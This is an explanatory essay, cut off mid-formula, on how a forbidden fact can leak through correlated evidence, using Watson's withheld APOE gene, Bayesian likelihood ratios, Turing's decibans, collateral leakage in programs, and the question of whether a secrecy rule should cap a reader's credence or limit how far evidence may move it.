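# Learning a forbidden fact from permitted evidence, and whether "not learning" can be defined as a limit on updating

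## How can someone learn a fact that was kept from them?

A person who isn't allowed to see a fact can often see other things that tend to go along with it, and use them to revise their opinion of the fact. Privacy researchers know this problem mostly from databases, where a hospital might delete the column of diagnoses but leave the column of prescriptions. It also occurs in offices and families, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake or trying to infer the fact. Let the forbidden fact, F, be a yes-or-no answer that a reasoner is not supposed to learn, and let the permitted evidence, E, be anything that the same reasoner may observe. How much can the reasoner learn about F from E?

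### Watson's missing gene

James Watson, who discovered the double-helix structure of DNA with Francis Crick, agreed to have his genome sequenced on the condition that one gene, APOE, be left out. According to a 2025 review, *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, he was concerned about the gene's association with Alzheimer's disease, which has no cure. Yu, Seltman and colleagues (2007) estimate in *Comprehensive analysis of APOE and selected proximate markers for late-onset Alzheimer's disease* that one version of the gene, ε4, raises the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's two- to fourfold. Shabani and Borry (2015) report in *Challenges of web-based personal genomic data sharing* that all information on the gene was removed at Watson's request. The rest of the genome became public.

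In 2008 the geneticists Dale Nyholt, Chang-En Yu and Peter Visscher pointed out in a letter, *On Jim Watson's APOE status: genetic information is hard to hide*, that the DNA on either side of the gap predicted the missing DNA. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so people who share a variant at one position tend to share the variants next to it. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium.

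Suppose variant A sits on a share p of all chromosomes and variant B, at another position, on a share q. If the two positions were independent, a chromosome would carry both variants with probability pq. *The Chills and Thrills of Whole Genome Sequencing* (2013) gives the probability under linkage disequilibrium as pq + D, where D is the disequilibrium between the two positions. Geneticists usually square D and rescale it into a measure of correlation called r², which runs from 0 (knowing the variant at one position doesn't help predict the variant at the other) to 1 (it predicts the other with certainty).

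Chang-En Yu and his colleagues had already measured how well nearby markers predict APOE variants. Markers are positions where people commonly differ by a single DNA letter, and the team read 50 of them in and around the gene in 550 people whom they describe as Caucasian. Two markers outside the gene had an r² above 0.5 with the position that separates ε4 from the common version, ε3. That position also clustered tightly with markers in a neighbouring gene, TOMM40, about 16,000 letters away. Distance was a poor guide to which markers were predictive, and some much closer to the ε4 position would have been useless.

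According to the review *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013), Nyholt's group inferred Watson's hidden APOE status from markers 15,000 letters away. The publishers of the genome then removed two million letters around the gene. The 21 markers that Yu and colleagues read inside APOE span about 5,300 letters, so hiding one small gene properly meant removing roughly 400 times its length in other data, most of it irrelevant to anyone worried about Alzheimer's.

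Even that cut affects only Watson's own sequence, and relatives share DNA. *Privacy in the Genomic Era* (2014) describes attacks that reconstruct a person's variants from what family members have posted online, using public tables of correlations to fill the gaps. The Icelandic company deCode Genetics used the country's genealogical records to infer variants of 200,000 living people who had never given it any DNA and had published nothing they could take down.

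The neighbours do not always reveal the gene. Beecham, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *APOE is not associated with Alzheimer Disease* (the title is ironic), showed that a study which fills in unread positions by statistics can miss even the APOE signal, because the method cannot fill in positions with confidence in regions of weak disequilibrium. The inference also needs a reference sample in which somebody has read both the hidden position and its neighbours. HapMap, the early public catalogue of human variation, did not supply this for APOE. Radmanesh, Devan and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of imputation to infer unobserved APOE epsilon alleles*, credit the later 1000 Genomes catalogue with making the inference possible from public panels. A genome published in the HapMap years therefore became more revealing about APOE later, because the reader's background knowledge had changed,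 although the genome had not. Background knowledge here means everything the reader already believes, including beliefs about which things go together.

### Credence, odds and the weight of a clue

*The Chills and Thrills of Whole Genome Sequencing* says that a reader can infer the hidden markers in the Watson case "(probabilistically)". Most of what follows depends on the inference being probabilistic, which takes some arithmetic to explain.

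A credence is the probability that a reasoner assigns to a statement. The prior is the credence before the reasoner sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Both can be expressed as odds, the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1, a credence of 75% is odds of 3, and a credence of 1% is odds of 1/99.

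The reason for the restatement is that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if F is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if F is false. Neither is the probability of F itself. A clue that is rare when F is true can still be strong evidence for F if it is much rarer when F is false. A clue, however vivid, that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of F.

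The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a clue adds its weight to the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, a ratio of 20 gives a weight of about 3.0, and a ratio of 1/20 gives about −3.0. Given some background knowledge, a clue's weight doesn't depend on the reasoner's prior, but the reasoner's final credence does.

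The APOE data give a real example of these ratios. Only one marker inside the gene has a substantial r² with the ε4 position, and it comes in two forms. In Yu and colleagues' counts, the rarer form appears on 225 of the 298 chromosomes that carry ε4 (75.5%) and on 3 of the 802 that do not (0.37%), a likelihood ratio of about 200. Among the people in the study without dementia, 15.5% of chromosomes carried ε4. Someone who started from that figure and saw the rarer form of the marker would reach a credence of about 97% that the chromosome carries ε4. Blanking out only the two letters that define the versions of APOE, while leaving the rest of the gene in place, would therefore hide very little.

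Watson had withheld the whole gene, so a reader had to rely on markers outside it. If r² is exactly 0.5 and we assume for simplicity that the marker variant and ε4 each sit on 15% of chromosomes, the likelihood ratio is about 17. Seeing the variant then raises the credence that a chromosome carries ε4 from 15% to about 75%. This evidence is much weaker than the marker inside the gene, but most people would still call it informative.

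The same marker can be nearly useless in another population. For the two outside markers that did well in their own sample, Yu and colleagues found r² values of 0.0 and 0.029 in Yoruba data from HapMap, and 0.08 and 0.101 in Japanese data, although they could not rule out errors in the readings. With the frequencies from the last example, an r² of 0.029 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and a posterior of about 29%. Someone who applied the European correlations to a Yoruba genome would be far too confident. A clue's likelihood ratio therefore depends on what else the reasoner believes.

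Anyone who forbids a fact has to decide which fact to forbid. Watson presumably cared about the disease, and the gene is only a clue to it. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 135 of the 193 Alzheimer's patients carried at least one copy of ε4, as did 70 of the 232 people without dementia, so the likelihood ratio for carrying ε4 is 2.3. By that measure, a reader would learn less about the disease from seeing the forbidden gene directly than about the gene from one good marker outside it.

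### Deduction is the extreme case

People often picture a secret leaking through deduction, where two known facts together imply a third. Deduction corresponds to the two extremes of the odds formula. If the evidence could not occur unless F were true, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the posterior is 100% from any prior above zero. If the evidence could not occur when F is true, the ratio is zero and so is the posterior. In Good's terms, the first kind of clue has infinite positive weight and the second has infinite negative weight.

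Any ratio between those ends can move a credence that began strictly between 0 and 100%, but never to either limit, so the reasoner never proves anything. A rule against deducing F therefore covers only the two ends, and a reasoner could obey it while going from 1% to 99.9% confidence in F.

Truly infinite ratios are also rarer than they seem. Among the people without dementia in Yu and colleagues' study, none of the 392 chromosomes lacking ε4 carried the rarer form of the marker inside the gene. Someone who saw only those people's data might take the marker as proof of ε4. The full sample has three exceptions, so the ratio is near 200 rather than infinite. Finding no cases among a few hundred is good evidence that something is rare, but it cannot show that it never happens. Much of what people call deduction in ordinary life probably also relies on treating a very large ratio as infinite.

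### The assistant and the diaries

A simpler example than the genetics one, though without real counts, is an assistant who keeps the diaries of a company's senior managers. The assistant must not learn whether the company is about to be sold, and the managers never mention it in the assistant's presence. But the assistant arranges their travel and meetings, and therefore sees those bookings. F is the answer to "is the company about to be sold?", and E is what appears in the diaries. The assistant knows that few companies are up for sale at any one time, and so begins with a credence of 1% that this one is about to be sold.

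The finance director asks for three trips in two weeks to the city where a larger competitor has its head office. Suppose the probability of such trips is 40% if a sale is under way and 2% if not, since finance directors also travel for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 20, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, a credence of about 17% that a sale is under way.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 10,000 companies in this position, 100 are about to be sold, and 40 of those show the trips. Of the other 9,900, 198 also show the trips. An assistant who sees the trips is therefore at one of 238 companies, 40 of which are about to be sold. A diary without such trips is evidence against a sale, though weaker, and should lower the assistant's estimate from 1% to about 0.6%.

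How far a clue moves the assistant depends heavily on the starting point. Here are several strengths of clue, from the 1% prior and from the 30% that an assistant might hold after reading rumours in the newspaper:

| Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Credence after starting at 1% | Credence after starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0% | 0% |
| 1/20 | −3.0 | 0.05% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 30% |
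| 2 | 0.7 | 2.0% | 46% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 17% | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 91% | 99.8% |
| ∞ | +∞ | 100% | 100% |

Both assistants saw the same trips booked in the diary and reasoned correctly from them, but the newspaper reader is now 90% confident of the secret and the colleague only 17%. It seems odd to say that the diary gave the secret to only one of them, and just as odd to say that both are now in the same position.

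The assistant who reached 17% has surely not learned, in the ordinary sense of the word, that the company is for sale. The assistant thinks a sale unlikely and would be right to say so if asked. In 198 of the 238 cases there is no sale, and the trips have made the assistant more confident of something false. But a ticket that pays £100 if the company is sold was worth £1 to the assistant before the bookings and is worth about £17 after them. An investor would pay for that difference, and the managers who imposed the secrecy would be dismayed to hear of it. A few more clues of modest strength could make the assistant confident that the company is for sale.

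It is also unclear what to measure. *Privacy in the Genomic Era* reports that, for genomes alone, Wagner (2015) compared 22 privacy metrics to find which best capture the loss that comes from correlated data. The managers will want to say that their rule has been broken somewhere between 1% and certainty, but it is unclear at what point the assistant has "learned" the forbidden fact. The rule might forbid credences above some level, or it might limit how far the diary may move them. Developers of AI systems face the same choice, because they try to keep some knowledge out of their models while leaving in much that correlates with it.

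## How do weak clues add up?

The three trips in the finance director's diary had a likelihood ratio of 20. Most of the evidence an assistant sees is far weaker, and much of it bears on the sale only indirectly. How much such clues reveal together depends less on their number than on how they relate to one another.

### Evidence at second hand

Suppose that finance directors often spend their evenings with outside lawyers while a sale is under way. Call the lawyers' presence X, and suppose they are present in 80% of cases with a sale (F) and 20% of cases without one. The assistant never sees the lawyers, but it does see whether the director cancels evening appointments. Call a cancellation E, and suppose the director cancels in 90% of cases when the lawyers are present and 10% of cases when they are not.

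E matches F when both links hold (probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or when both fail and the errors cancel (probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), for a total of 74% of the time. Seeing the lawyers would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, while seeing the cancelled evenings has a ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. If the assistant starts with a credence of 1%, seeing the lawyers would raise it to 3.9%, and seeing the cancelled evenings raises it to 2.8%.

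Evidence weakens quickly as it passes through a longer chain. A match rate of 80% is 30 points better than a coin toss, and each 90% reliable link keeps four-fifths of that advantage. If news of the lawyers passed through ten people, each 90% reliable, before it reached the assistant, it would match F 53% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.14.

All of this assumes that E depends on F only through X. Philosophers say that X then "screens off" E from F. As Roche and Shogenji explain in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, this means that once you know whether X is true, E makes no further difference to the probability of F. Reading the diary, however carefully, then can't give you stronger evidence about F than seeing the lawyers would. Researchers in quantitative information flow have generalised this result.

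The assumption can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a director who wants to avoid attention during a sale might cancel only a quarter of the appointments that clash with the lawyers. The probability of a cancelled evening is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 22% if there is a sale, and 26% if there isn't. The ratio is 0.85, so a cancelled evening is now weak evidence against a sale. Yet cancellations match the lawyers' presence about 90% of the time across all companies, because 99 companies in 100 are not for sale and their directors have nothing to hide. Someone who checked each link of the chain against ordinary companies would therefore find nothing wrong with either.

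### Clues that multiply

Alan Turing based the methods in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that remained classified for decades, on multiplying likelihood ratios. In his introductory example, he estimates the probability that a man died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the odds start at 1 to 4. We then learn that the man died in his bed, that his father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using made-up statistics, some of which he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", Turing gives these clues likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10. They multiply to 64, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 16 to 1, or a credence of 20% into one of 94%.

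A codebreaker might have thousands of such factors to combine, so Turing added their logarithms. His unit was the deciban, a tenth of the weight needed to multiply the odds by ten. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26.

Suppose a diary entry appears with probability 12% if a sale is under way and 10% if not. Its ratio is 1.2, slightly less than a deciban, and it moves the assistant from 1% to 1.2%. A manager would have little reason to hide it. But twenty such clues, if they are independent of one another both when there is a sale and when there isn't, have a combined ratio of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and move the assistant from 1% to 28%. Twenty-six would make a sale more likely than not, and forty-two would bring the assistant to 95%.

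The assistant also has to count the entries that did not appear. Suppose such an entry could have turned up in 200 places in the diary and did in twenty, exactly the number expected if the company is not for sale. Each of the 180 blanks has a ratio of 0.88/0.90, about 0.98, and together they outweigh the twenty hits, giving an overall ratio of 0.67. Getting back to a ratio near 40 would take about forty hits in 200. So the figure of 28% is right for an assistant who looked in twenty places and found something in all of them, but badly wrong for one who looked through the whole diary and remembered only the suspicious entries.

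Turing's codebreakers scored evidence both for and against a possible key. They used the key to decode a column of letters and checked whether the result looked like English. In Turing's worked example, the nine letters include three S's, which together multiply the odds on the key by about 7, and a Q, which divides them by about 20. All nine letters together reduce the odds to about a seventh of what they were.

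### Clues that repeat one another

Multiplication is correct only if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that among companies that are being sold, seeing one clue doesn't change the probability of another, and the same is true among companies that are not being sold. The clues will usually still be related overall, since each of them tends to go with F.

Turing assumes that if we already knew the dead man had died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor would not make it any more likely that he died in bed. Even this is doubtful, because a man too frail for the stairs might well sleep on the ground floor and die in bed, whatever he died of. Turing admits that the corresponding assumption about the letters of a cipher is "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

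In a diary it may not be even that. A flight, a hotel, two taxis and a moved dentist's appointment may all come from one trip, and an assistant who has seen the flight learns almost nothing more from the rest. Here is what twenty entries with a ratio of 1.2 are worth if some of them are simply copies of others:

| Separate clues among the twenty | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence after starting at 1% |
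|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 28% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2% |

An assistant who treats the copies as independent will reach 28% in every row.

Clues can also repeat one another without being copies. In the lawyers example, suppose the assistant sees three signs of their presence: cancelled evenings, late taxis and sandwich orders. Each sign matches the lawyers' presence 90% of the time and errs independently of the others, so each alone has a ratio of about 2.8 for the sale. Multiplying the three ratios gives 23, and a credence of 19%, but the correct ratio is just under 4, and the correct credence is 3.9%. Together, the signs can only convince the assistant that the lawyers are in the building, and their presence has a ratio of 4 for the sale, so even a hundred more signs of the lawyers would not raise the ratio above 4.

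The multiplication rule needs no assumption if each clue, taken in any order, is given the likelihood ratio it has for someone who has already seen the earlier ones. In the example with the lawyers, the cancelled evenings contribute 2.8, the taxis 1.34 and the sandwiches 1.04. Likewise, two markers in Watson's genome that are inherited in the same stretch of DNA provide mostly the same information, so a reader who multiplied their separate ratios would become too sure of Watson's APOE status.

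The exact rule is much harder to use because someone has to know how every clue relates to all the others. The usual shortcut is to treat the clues as independent, but when clues repeat one another, this overstates how strongly they support a conclusion. A reasoner who takes the shortcut may become confident of the forbidden fact on evidence that does not justify it.

### Correlation does not always carry over

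E can be positively correlated with X, and X with F, even when E and F are unrelated. Suppose we toss a fair penny and a fair pound coin and count the heads. The count averages 1.5 when the penny lands heads and 0.5 when it lands tails, so it is positively correlated with the penny landing heads. The same is true of the pound. But the two tosses are independent, so knowing how the penny landed doesn't help predict how the pound landed.

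The count correlates fairly strongly with each coin, at 0.71. On the geneticists' scale that is an r² of 0.5, about what the better markers outside the APOE gene achieved. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the geometry. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, and 0.71 is the cosine of 45 degrees. Two angles of 45 degrees can add up to a right angle, whose cosine is zero, so the two coins can still be uncorrelated. Stronger correlations narrow the range of possibilities. If two variables each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out such ranges for people who want to connect a finding from one study to a finding from another.

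The same failure appears in real data. A Good Morning America article cites an example from the *American Statistician* about the New York Yankees. Players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but it did not follow that players with more triples tended to have more home runs. Roche and Shogenji offer another example. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it likelier that she has a doctorate, and learning that she has a doctorate makes it likelier that she is well paid.

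Evidence for one claim can fail to support a second claim, even when the second follows deductively from the first. Roche and Shogenji discuss a visitor to a zoo who sees what looks like a zebra. If the animal is a zebra, it certainly isn't a mule disguised as a zebra. Suppose that before looking, the visitor assigned a probability of 90% to a zebra, 1% to a disguised mule and 9% to something that looks like neither. Seeing stripes rules out the last possibility and raises the probability of a zebra to 98.9%. It also raises the probability of a disguised mule from 1% to 1.1%, so the visitor becomes slightly less confident that the animal isn't a disguised mule.

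Screening off rules these cases out. In *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003), Tomoji Shogenji proved that if E supports X, X supports F, and X screens off E from F, then E supports F. His later paper with Roche relies on a weaker condition, which lets E also affect F by another route as long as the extra effect is never negative. The discreet finance director example fails even the weaker condition, because once the assistant knows the lawyers are there, a cancelled evening counts against a sale.

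So if a manager mapped what correlates with what and hid every diary entry within two steps of the sale, the manager would hide many harmless entries and miss some dangerous ones, because an entry may have no correlation with the sale and still give it away.

### Harmless apart, decisive together

Suppose a penny and a pound coin are tossed, with all four outcomes equally likely, and the forbidden fact is whether the penny landed heads. Someone proposes to release two statements: "the pound landed heads" and "the two coins match". Each statement alone leaves two outcomes, and the penny is heads in one of them. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the credence at 50%. Together they leave only one outcome, in which the penny is heads.

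Each statement alone has zero weight of evidence, but together they have infinite weight. The weights don't add because the statements are not conditionally independent. If the penny is heads, "the pound landed heads" and "the coins match" are true in exactly the same cases. If the penny is tails, they can never both be true. Ignoring this dependence made the evidence look too strong in the flight and hotel example, but here it makes the evidence look worthless. The one-time pad, the simplest unbreakable cipher, works the same way, with the pound as the key and "match" or "differ" as the coded message.

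The effect also occurs when the evidence is uncertain. The reasoner might hear about the pound from one source and about the match from another, with each source right 90% of the time. Each report still has a ratio of 1 by itself, but together they give the right answer about the penny 82% of the time, a ratio of about 4.6.

In an office, the clues might be in two records that different people keep. The chair's diary lists a meeting in room 4 at ten on Tuesday, which is unremarkable because the chair has meetings every day. The building's visitors' book lists a banker who arranges company sales going to the same room at the same time. That is also unremarkable on its own, because several companies share the building. Someone who reads both records can infer that the chair is probably meeting the banker, perhaps about selling the company.

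Limiting what each item of evidence reveals by itself therefore doesn't necessarily limit what the collection reveals. Whether an item is safe depends on what the reasoner already knows, so a vetter needs its likelihood ratio for someone who has seen everything released so far. Once "the pound landed heads" has been released, "the coins match" has an infinite ratio, and a vetter who keeps track of releases will block it, though the gap this leaves may itself be a clue. If two vetters each approve one of these statements without consulting each other, the secret gets out even though each statement is safe by itself.

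Checking pairs is not enough. If we add a third coin, say a euro, we can release three statements: the pound is heads, the euro is heads, and the number of heads among all three coins is even. Any two of these leave the penny at 50%, but all three together show that it is tails. The same method works with any number of coins. Twenty diary entries make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, which is too many to check by hand.

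The vetter also does not control all the items. The catalogue of strangers' DNA that later made genomes like Watson's more revealing about APOE was harmless to him by itself. Its compilers had no reason to ask what it would reveal when combined with his genome, and Watson could not have vetted a catalogue that did not yet exist.

### Collateral leakage

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to prove that programs don't leak secrets. The convenient way to check a program is to work out how much an observer learns about each variable it uses. In *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016) show why this can miss a leak. If an observer knows that a variable in the program is correlated with one outside it, the program may reveal something about the outside variable too, even if the programmer has never heard of it. They call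 this collateral leakage.

In their example, two users, Lax and Strict, must each replace a password. There are only three possible passwords, A, B and C, all equally likely. Lax picks a new password at random and may pick the old one again, while Strict has to choose a different one. An attacker then looks over the user's shoulder and learns that one of the three is not the new password.

In both cases, the attacker has ruled out one of three possibilities for the new password and considers the other two equally likely. The attacker learns nothing about the old password with Lax, but does learn something about it with Strict. Suppose the attacker has noticed that the new password isn't A. If the old password was A, the new one is certainly something else, and the attacker had a 1/2 chance of noticing that it isn't A. If the old password was B, there was a 1/2 chance that the new one wasn't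 A, and then a 1/2 chance that the attacker would notice this, so the overall chance was 1/4. The same is true if the old password was C. The attacker's credence that the old password was A therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

If Strict used the old password for both Facebook and Twitter and has changed only the Facebook one, the attacker now has a better chance of getting into the Twitter account. The program that changed the Facebook password has no connection with Twitter. Bordenabe and colleagues remark that many IT departments would impose Strict's rule, although Strict is the one whose other account is at risk.

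*Abstract Hidden Markov Models* (McIver, Morgan and Rabehaja, 2017) treats this as a problem about building large systems from small parts. Two programs that are equally secure when run alone may not be equally secure inside a system with other variables. A follow-up by the original team, *Reasoning about distributed secrets* (2017), studies systems with several secrets, where changing some affects the confidentiality of the rest.

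Someone who has to approve a program can bound its collateral leakage without listing every variable that might correlate with a password, which nobody could do. The program reads only its own variable, so its output can depend on the outside secret only through that variable. The screening-off assumption, which the assistant had to take on trust, therefore holds here by construction. Bordenabe and colleagues use this to prove that the most a program can leak about its own variable is also the most it can leak about anything correlated with it.

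They apply the result to encryption keys, because other researchers had found that supposedly unrelated keys sometimes share the prime numbers they were made from. A common method of encryption repeatedly divides the secret key by 2, and an eavesdropper may be able to tell each time whether there was a remainder, which would reveal the whole key. If the program secretly chooses at random between dividing by 2, 3 and 5, the leak from an eight-bit key falls from 8 bits to 3.51. Each leaked bit doubles the eavesdropper's chance of guessing the key on the first try, so that chance still rises from 1 in 256 to about 1 in 22. But the eavesdropper can learn at most 3.51 bits about any other key, including one on a machine that the programmer doesn't know exists.

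A vetter using the same ceiling would have caught the leak in the two-coin example without knowing about the pound. Whether the coins match is one bit of information, and one bit is enough to double the chance of guessing the penny, from a half to certainty. But the vetter would have to treat every released bit as though it might complete the secret, and an assistant can't keep a diary without seeing a great many bits.

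## Should the rule forbid a belief or limit a change in credence?

The managers who want to keep a sale secret could tell their assistant "don't come to believe that the company is for sale" or "don't let the diaries change your opinion about a sale by more than a certain amount". The ban on the belief sounds like what people normally mean by keeping a secret, and it is much easier to explain to an assistant, but it runs into problems once somebody specifies how confident the assistant must be to count as believing.

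### A ceiling on credence

The "Lockean thesis", which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke, is the view that believing something is having a high enough credence in it. If that is right, a ban on believing F is a ban on letting one's credence in F reach some threshold t. No value of t is obviously right, so suppose the managers choose 90%.

An assistant who starts at 1% and reads enough in the diaries to reach 89% has obeyed the ban, even though that takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 800, or 29 of Turing's decibans. A colleague who starts at 89% and reads one entry with a ratio of 1.25, slightly less than one deciban, reaches 91% and has broken the ban. If the managers could hide only one of these two bodies of evidence, they would probably hide the first.

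An assistant with a cousin at an investment bank might be 95% sure of the sale before opening a diary. This assistant would be in breach without having seen any evidence at work, and could comply only by forgetting what the cousin said or by finding evidence against a sale. An entry with a ratio of 0.3 would be enough, since it would lower the assistant's credence to 85%. The ban would therefore give this assistant a reason to search the diaries for clues about the sale, which the managers want to prevent.

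Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they ask whether an intruder's best guess about somebody is correct. In *Bayesian Estimation of Disclosure Risks for Multiply Imputed, Synthetic Data*, Reiter, Wang and Zhang (2014) invented a database of 1,000 people with four yes-or-no attributes each, in which exactly one person had a zero for all four. They then replaced the whole database with synthetic records drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. Their intruder knows every original record except that person's and initially gives each of the 16 possible combinations of attributes the same probability.

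With one setting of the model, the synthetic data give the unusual person no protection, because the model almost never produces a record of four zeros unless a real person has one. With another setting, four zeros is still the intruder's best guess, but two other combinations are almost as probable. The best guess is correct in both cases, so a test that only counts correct guesses can't distinguish a complete disclosure from a slight hint. Reiter and colleagues mention that an agency could also divide the intruder's posterior by the prior, which would separate the two cases.

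### The forbidden thing is a question

The ban on believing in a sale covers only one of the two possible answers. Suppose the assistant who has read rumours in the newspaper, and so starts with a credence of 30% in a sale, finds that the finance director, the chair and the company's lawyer are all on holiday for the whole month. The assistant concludes that there is almost certainly no sale, and its credence drops to 0.1%. Its credence never came near 90%, but it now knows whether there is a sale, which is what the managers wanted to keep secret.

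Announcing a ban on learning only the true answer would also reveal that answer. If the managers said "You must not find out that the company is for sale", the assistant would learn that it is. Watson avoided this problem by asking the publishers to leave out his APOE gene whichever version he had. If publishers left out the gene only for people who carried ε4, every reader would know that a blank meant ε4. The managers therefore need to forbid learning the answer to "Is the company for sale?", whether that answer is "yes" or "no".

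Requiring the assistant's credence in a sale to stay between 10% and 90% doesn't fix the rule, because nearly everyone would break it before reading anything. The ordinary assistant starts at 1%, so it is already 99% sure that there is no sale.

This is close to a well-known difficulty for the Lockean thesis, Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you can be 99.9% sure that any particular ticket will lose. If high credence is enough for belief, you believe of each ticket that it will lose. If you combine these beliefs, you believe that every ticket will lose, although you know that one will win. Some philosophers answer that we aren't always entitled to combine beliefs this way, and others that high credence isn't enough for belief. Whichever is right, a ticket holder who is 99.9% sure of losing hasn't learned anything about the draw, and a two-sided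 ceiling doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has read the result.

The failure to combine also means that someone can learn a secret in pieces without breaking the rule. Suppose the managers forbid belief in the single statement "the company is for sale and the buyer is the large competitor", and set the ceiling at 90%. An assistant who is 94% sure that there is a sale, and 94% sure that the competitor would be the buyer if there were one, is only 88% sure of the whole statement, so the assistant has obeyed the rule.

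### Firm and firmer

Rudolf Carnap noticed that "to confirm" can mean either to make a hypothesis firm or to make it firmer. Error Statistics, a blog on the philosophy of statistics, quotes his view that the verb more often suggests "making firmer". Evidence can make a hypothesis firmer and still leave it less probable than its negation, as when seeing three trips in the diary raised the assistant's credence from 1% to 17%. A ceiling on credence limits only how firm the hypothesis may become. The alternative is to limit how much the diaries may raise or lower the assistant's credence in either answer.

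Statisticians have given a reason to prefer limiting the change in credence. According to *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), McClure and Reiter argued in 2012 that an intruder's posterior alone cannot show how risky a data release was, because it doesn't account for what the intruder knew beforehand. Someone who is 95% sure of your diagnosis after reading a hospital's statistics may have been 95% sure before, so the effect of the statistics has to be measured by the change.

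The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In *Differential privacy and statistical disclosure risk measures*, McClure and Reiter used simulations to compare intruders' posteriors with differential privacy, a standard that limits how strongly a release can depend on any one person's data. They found that the posteriors could be small even when the limit was very loose. A low posterior therefore doesn't prove that the release could not have revealed much. The intruder may just have started with a low prior, or the particular data may have happened not to reveal anything.

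### Which change?

A limit on movement needs a scale. The simplest candidates are the difference between posterior and prior, the posterior divided by the prior, and the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. For a yes-or-no fact the ratio of odds is just the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The three can give very different readings of the same change:

| Change in credence | Difference | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
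|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 99% | 49 points | 2.0 | 99 |
| 0.01% to 1.01% | 1 point | 101 | 102 |
| 99% to 99.99% | 1 point | 1.0 | 101 |
| 1% to 17% (the three trips) | 16 points | 17 | 20 |
| 30% to 90% (the three trips) | 60 points | 3.0 | 20 |

The ratio of probabilities is about the same for a move from 1% to 2%, which leaves the assistant nearly as ignorant as before, and a move from 50% to 99%, which nearly settles the matter. Because probabilities stop at 100%, even absolute proof only doubles a credence of 50%, so an assistant who starts there could read the minutes of the board meeting and stay within a limit of 2.

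A limit on the ratio of new to old credence also depends on how the question is worded. Going from 50% to 99% on "the company is for sale" means going from 50% to 1% on "the company is not for sale", which divides the credence by 50. The same update would stay within a twofold limit under one wording and far exceed it under the other. With odds, swapping the answers turns a factor of 99 into a factor of 1/99. These are equal and opposite weights of evidence, so a limit that applies in both directions gives the same result under either wording.

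The difference passes this test too, since a rise of 49 points in one answer is a fall of 49 points in the other. It can also be expressed in money. The three trips added about £16 to what one assistant would pay for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a sale, and £60 to what the other would. But the same clue can change two readers' credences by different amounts, so the managers would need to know each reader's credence before they could apply this measure to a diary entry. Equal rises can also require evidence of very different strengths. Going from 50% to 51% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.04, going from 0.01% to 1.01% takes one of about 100, and going from 99% to 100% takes an infinite one.

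The trips multiply the odds by 20 for both assistants, so the odds scale is the natural one for a rule about evidence rather than about readers.

Philosophers of science have argued for decades, without agreement, over how to measure the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, pointed out that they use several measures that aren't equivalent, and that many of their arguments implicitly depend on which one they pick. Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, added that no single measure makes all the important arguments valid. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, concludes that the only good candidate for an interval scale, one like the Celsius scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, is the log-likelihood measure, which is Good's weight of evidence. The managers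 don't need to settle the general dispute, because they want a measure for only one job. It should treat both answers alike and not vary with the reader's prior, and of the three scales in the table, only the odds do both.

The choice matters less than the table suggests if the limit has to hold for every possible reader. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who is trying to find out whether a certain person is in a database. It proves that a limit on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a limit on the ratio of probabilities, and also to one on their difference, provided that these hold whatever the adversary's prior. For example, evidence that takes one reader from 50% to 99% nearly doubles that reader's credence, but the same evidence takes a reader who started at 1% to 50%, so a twofold limit on the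 ratio of probabilities that holds for both readers has to rule it out.

Their formula for the difference is also useful for translating an odds limit into something more familiar. If evidence may multiply or divide the odds by at most k, no one's credence can move by more than

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

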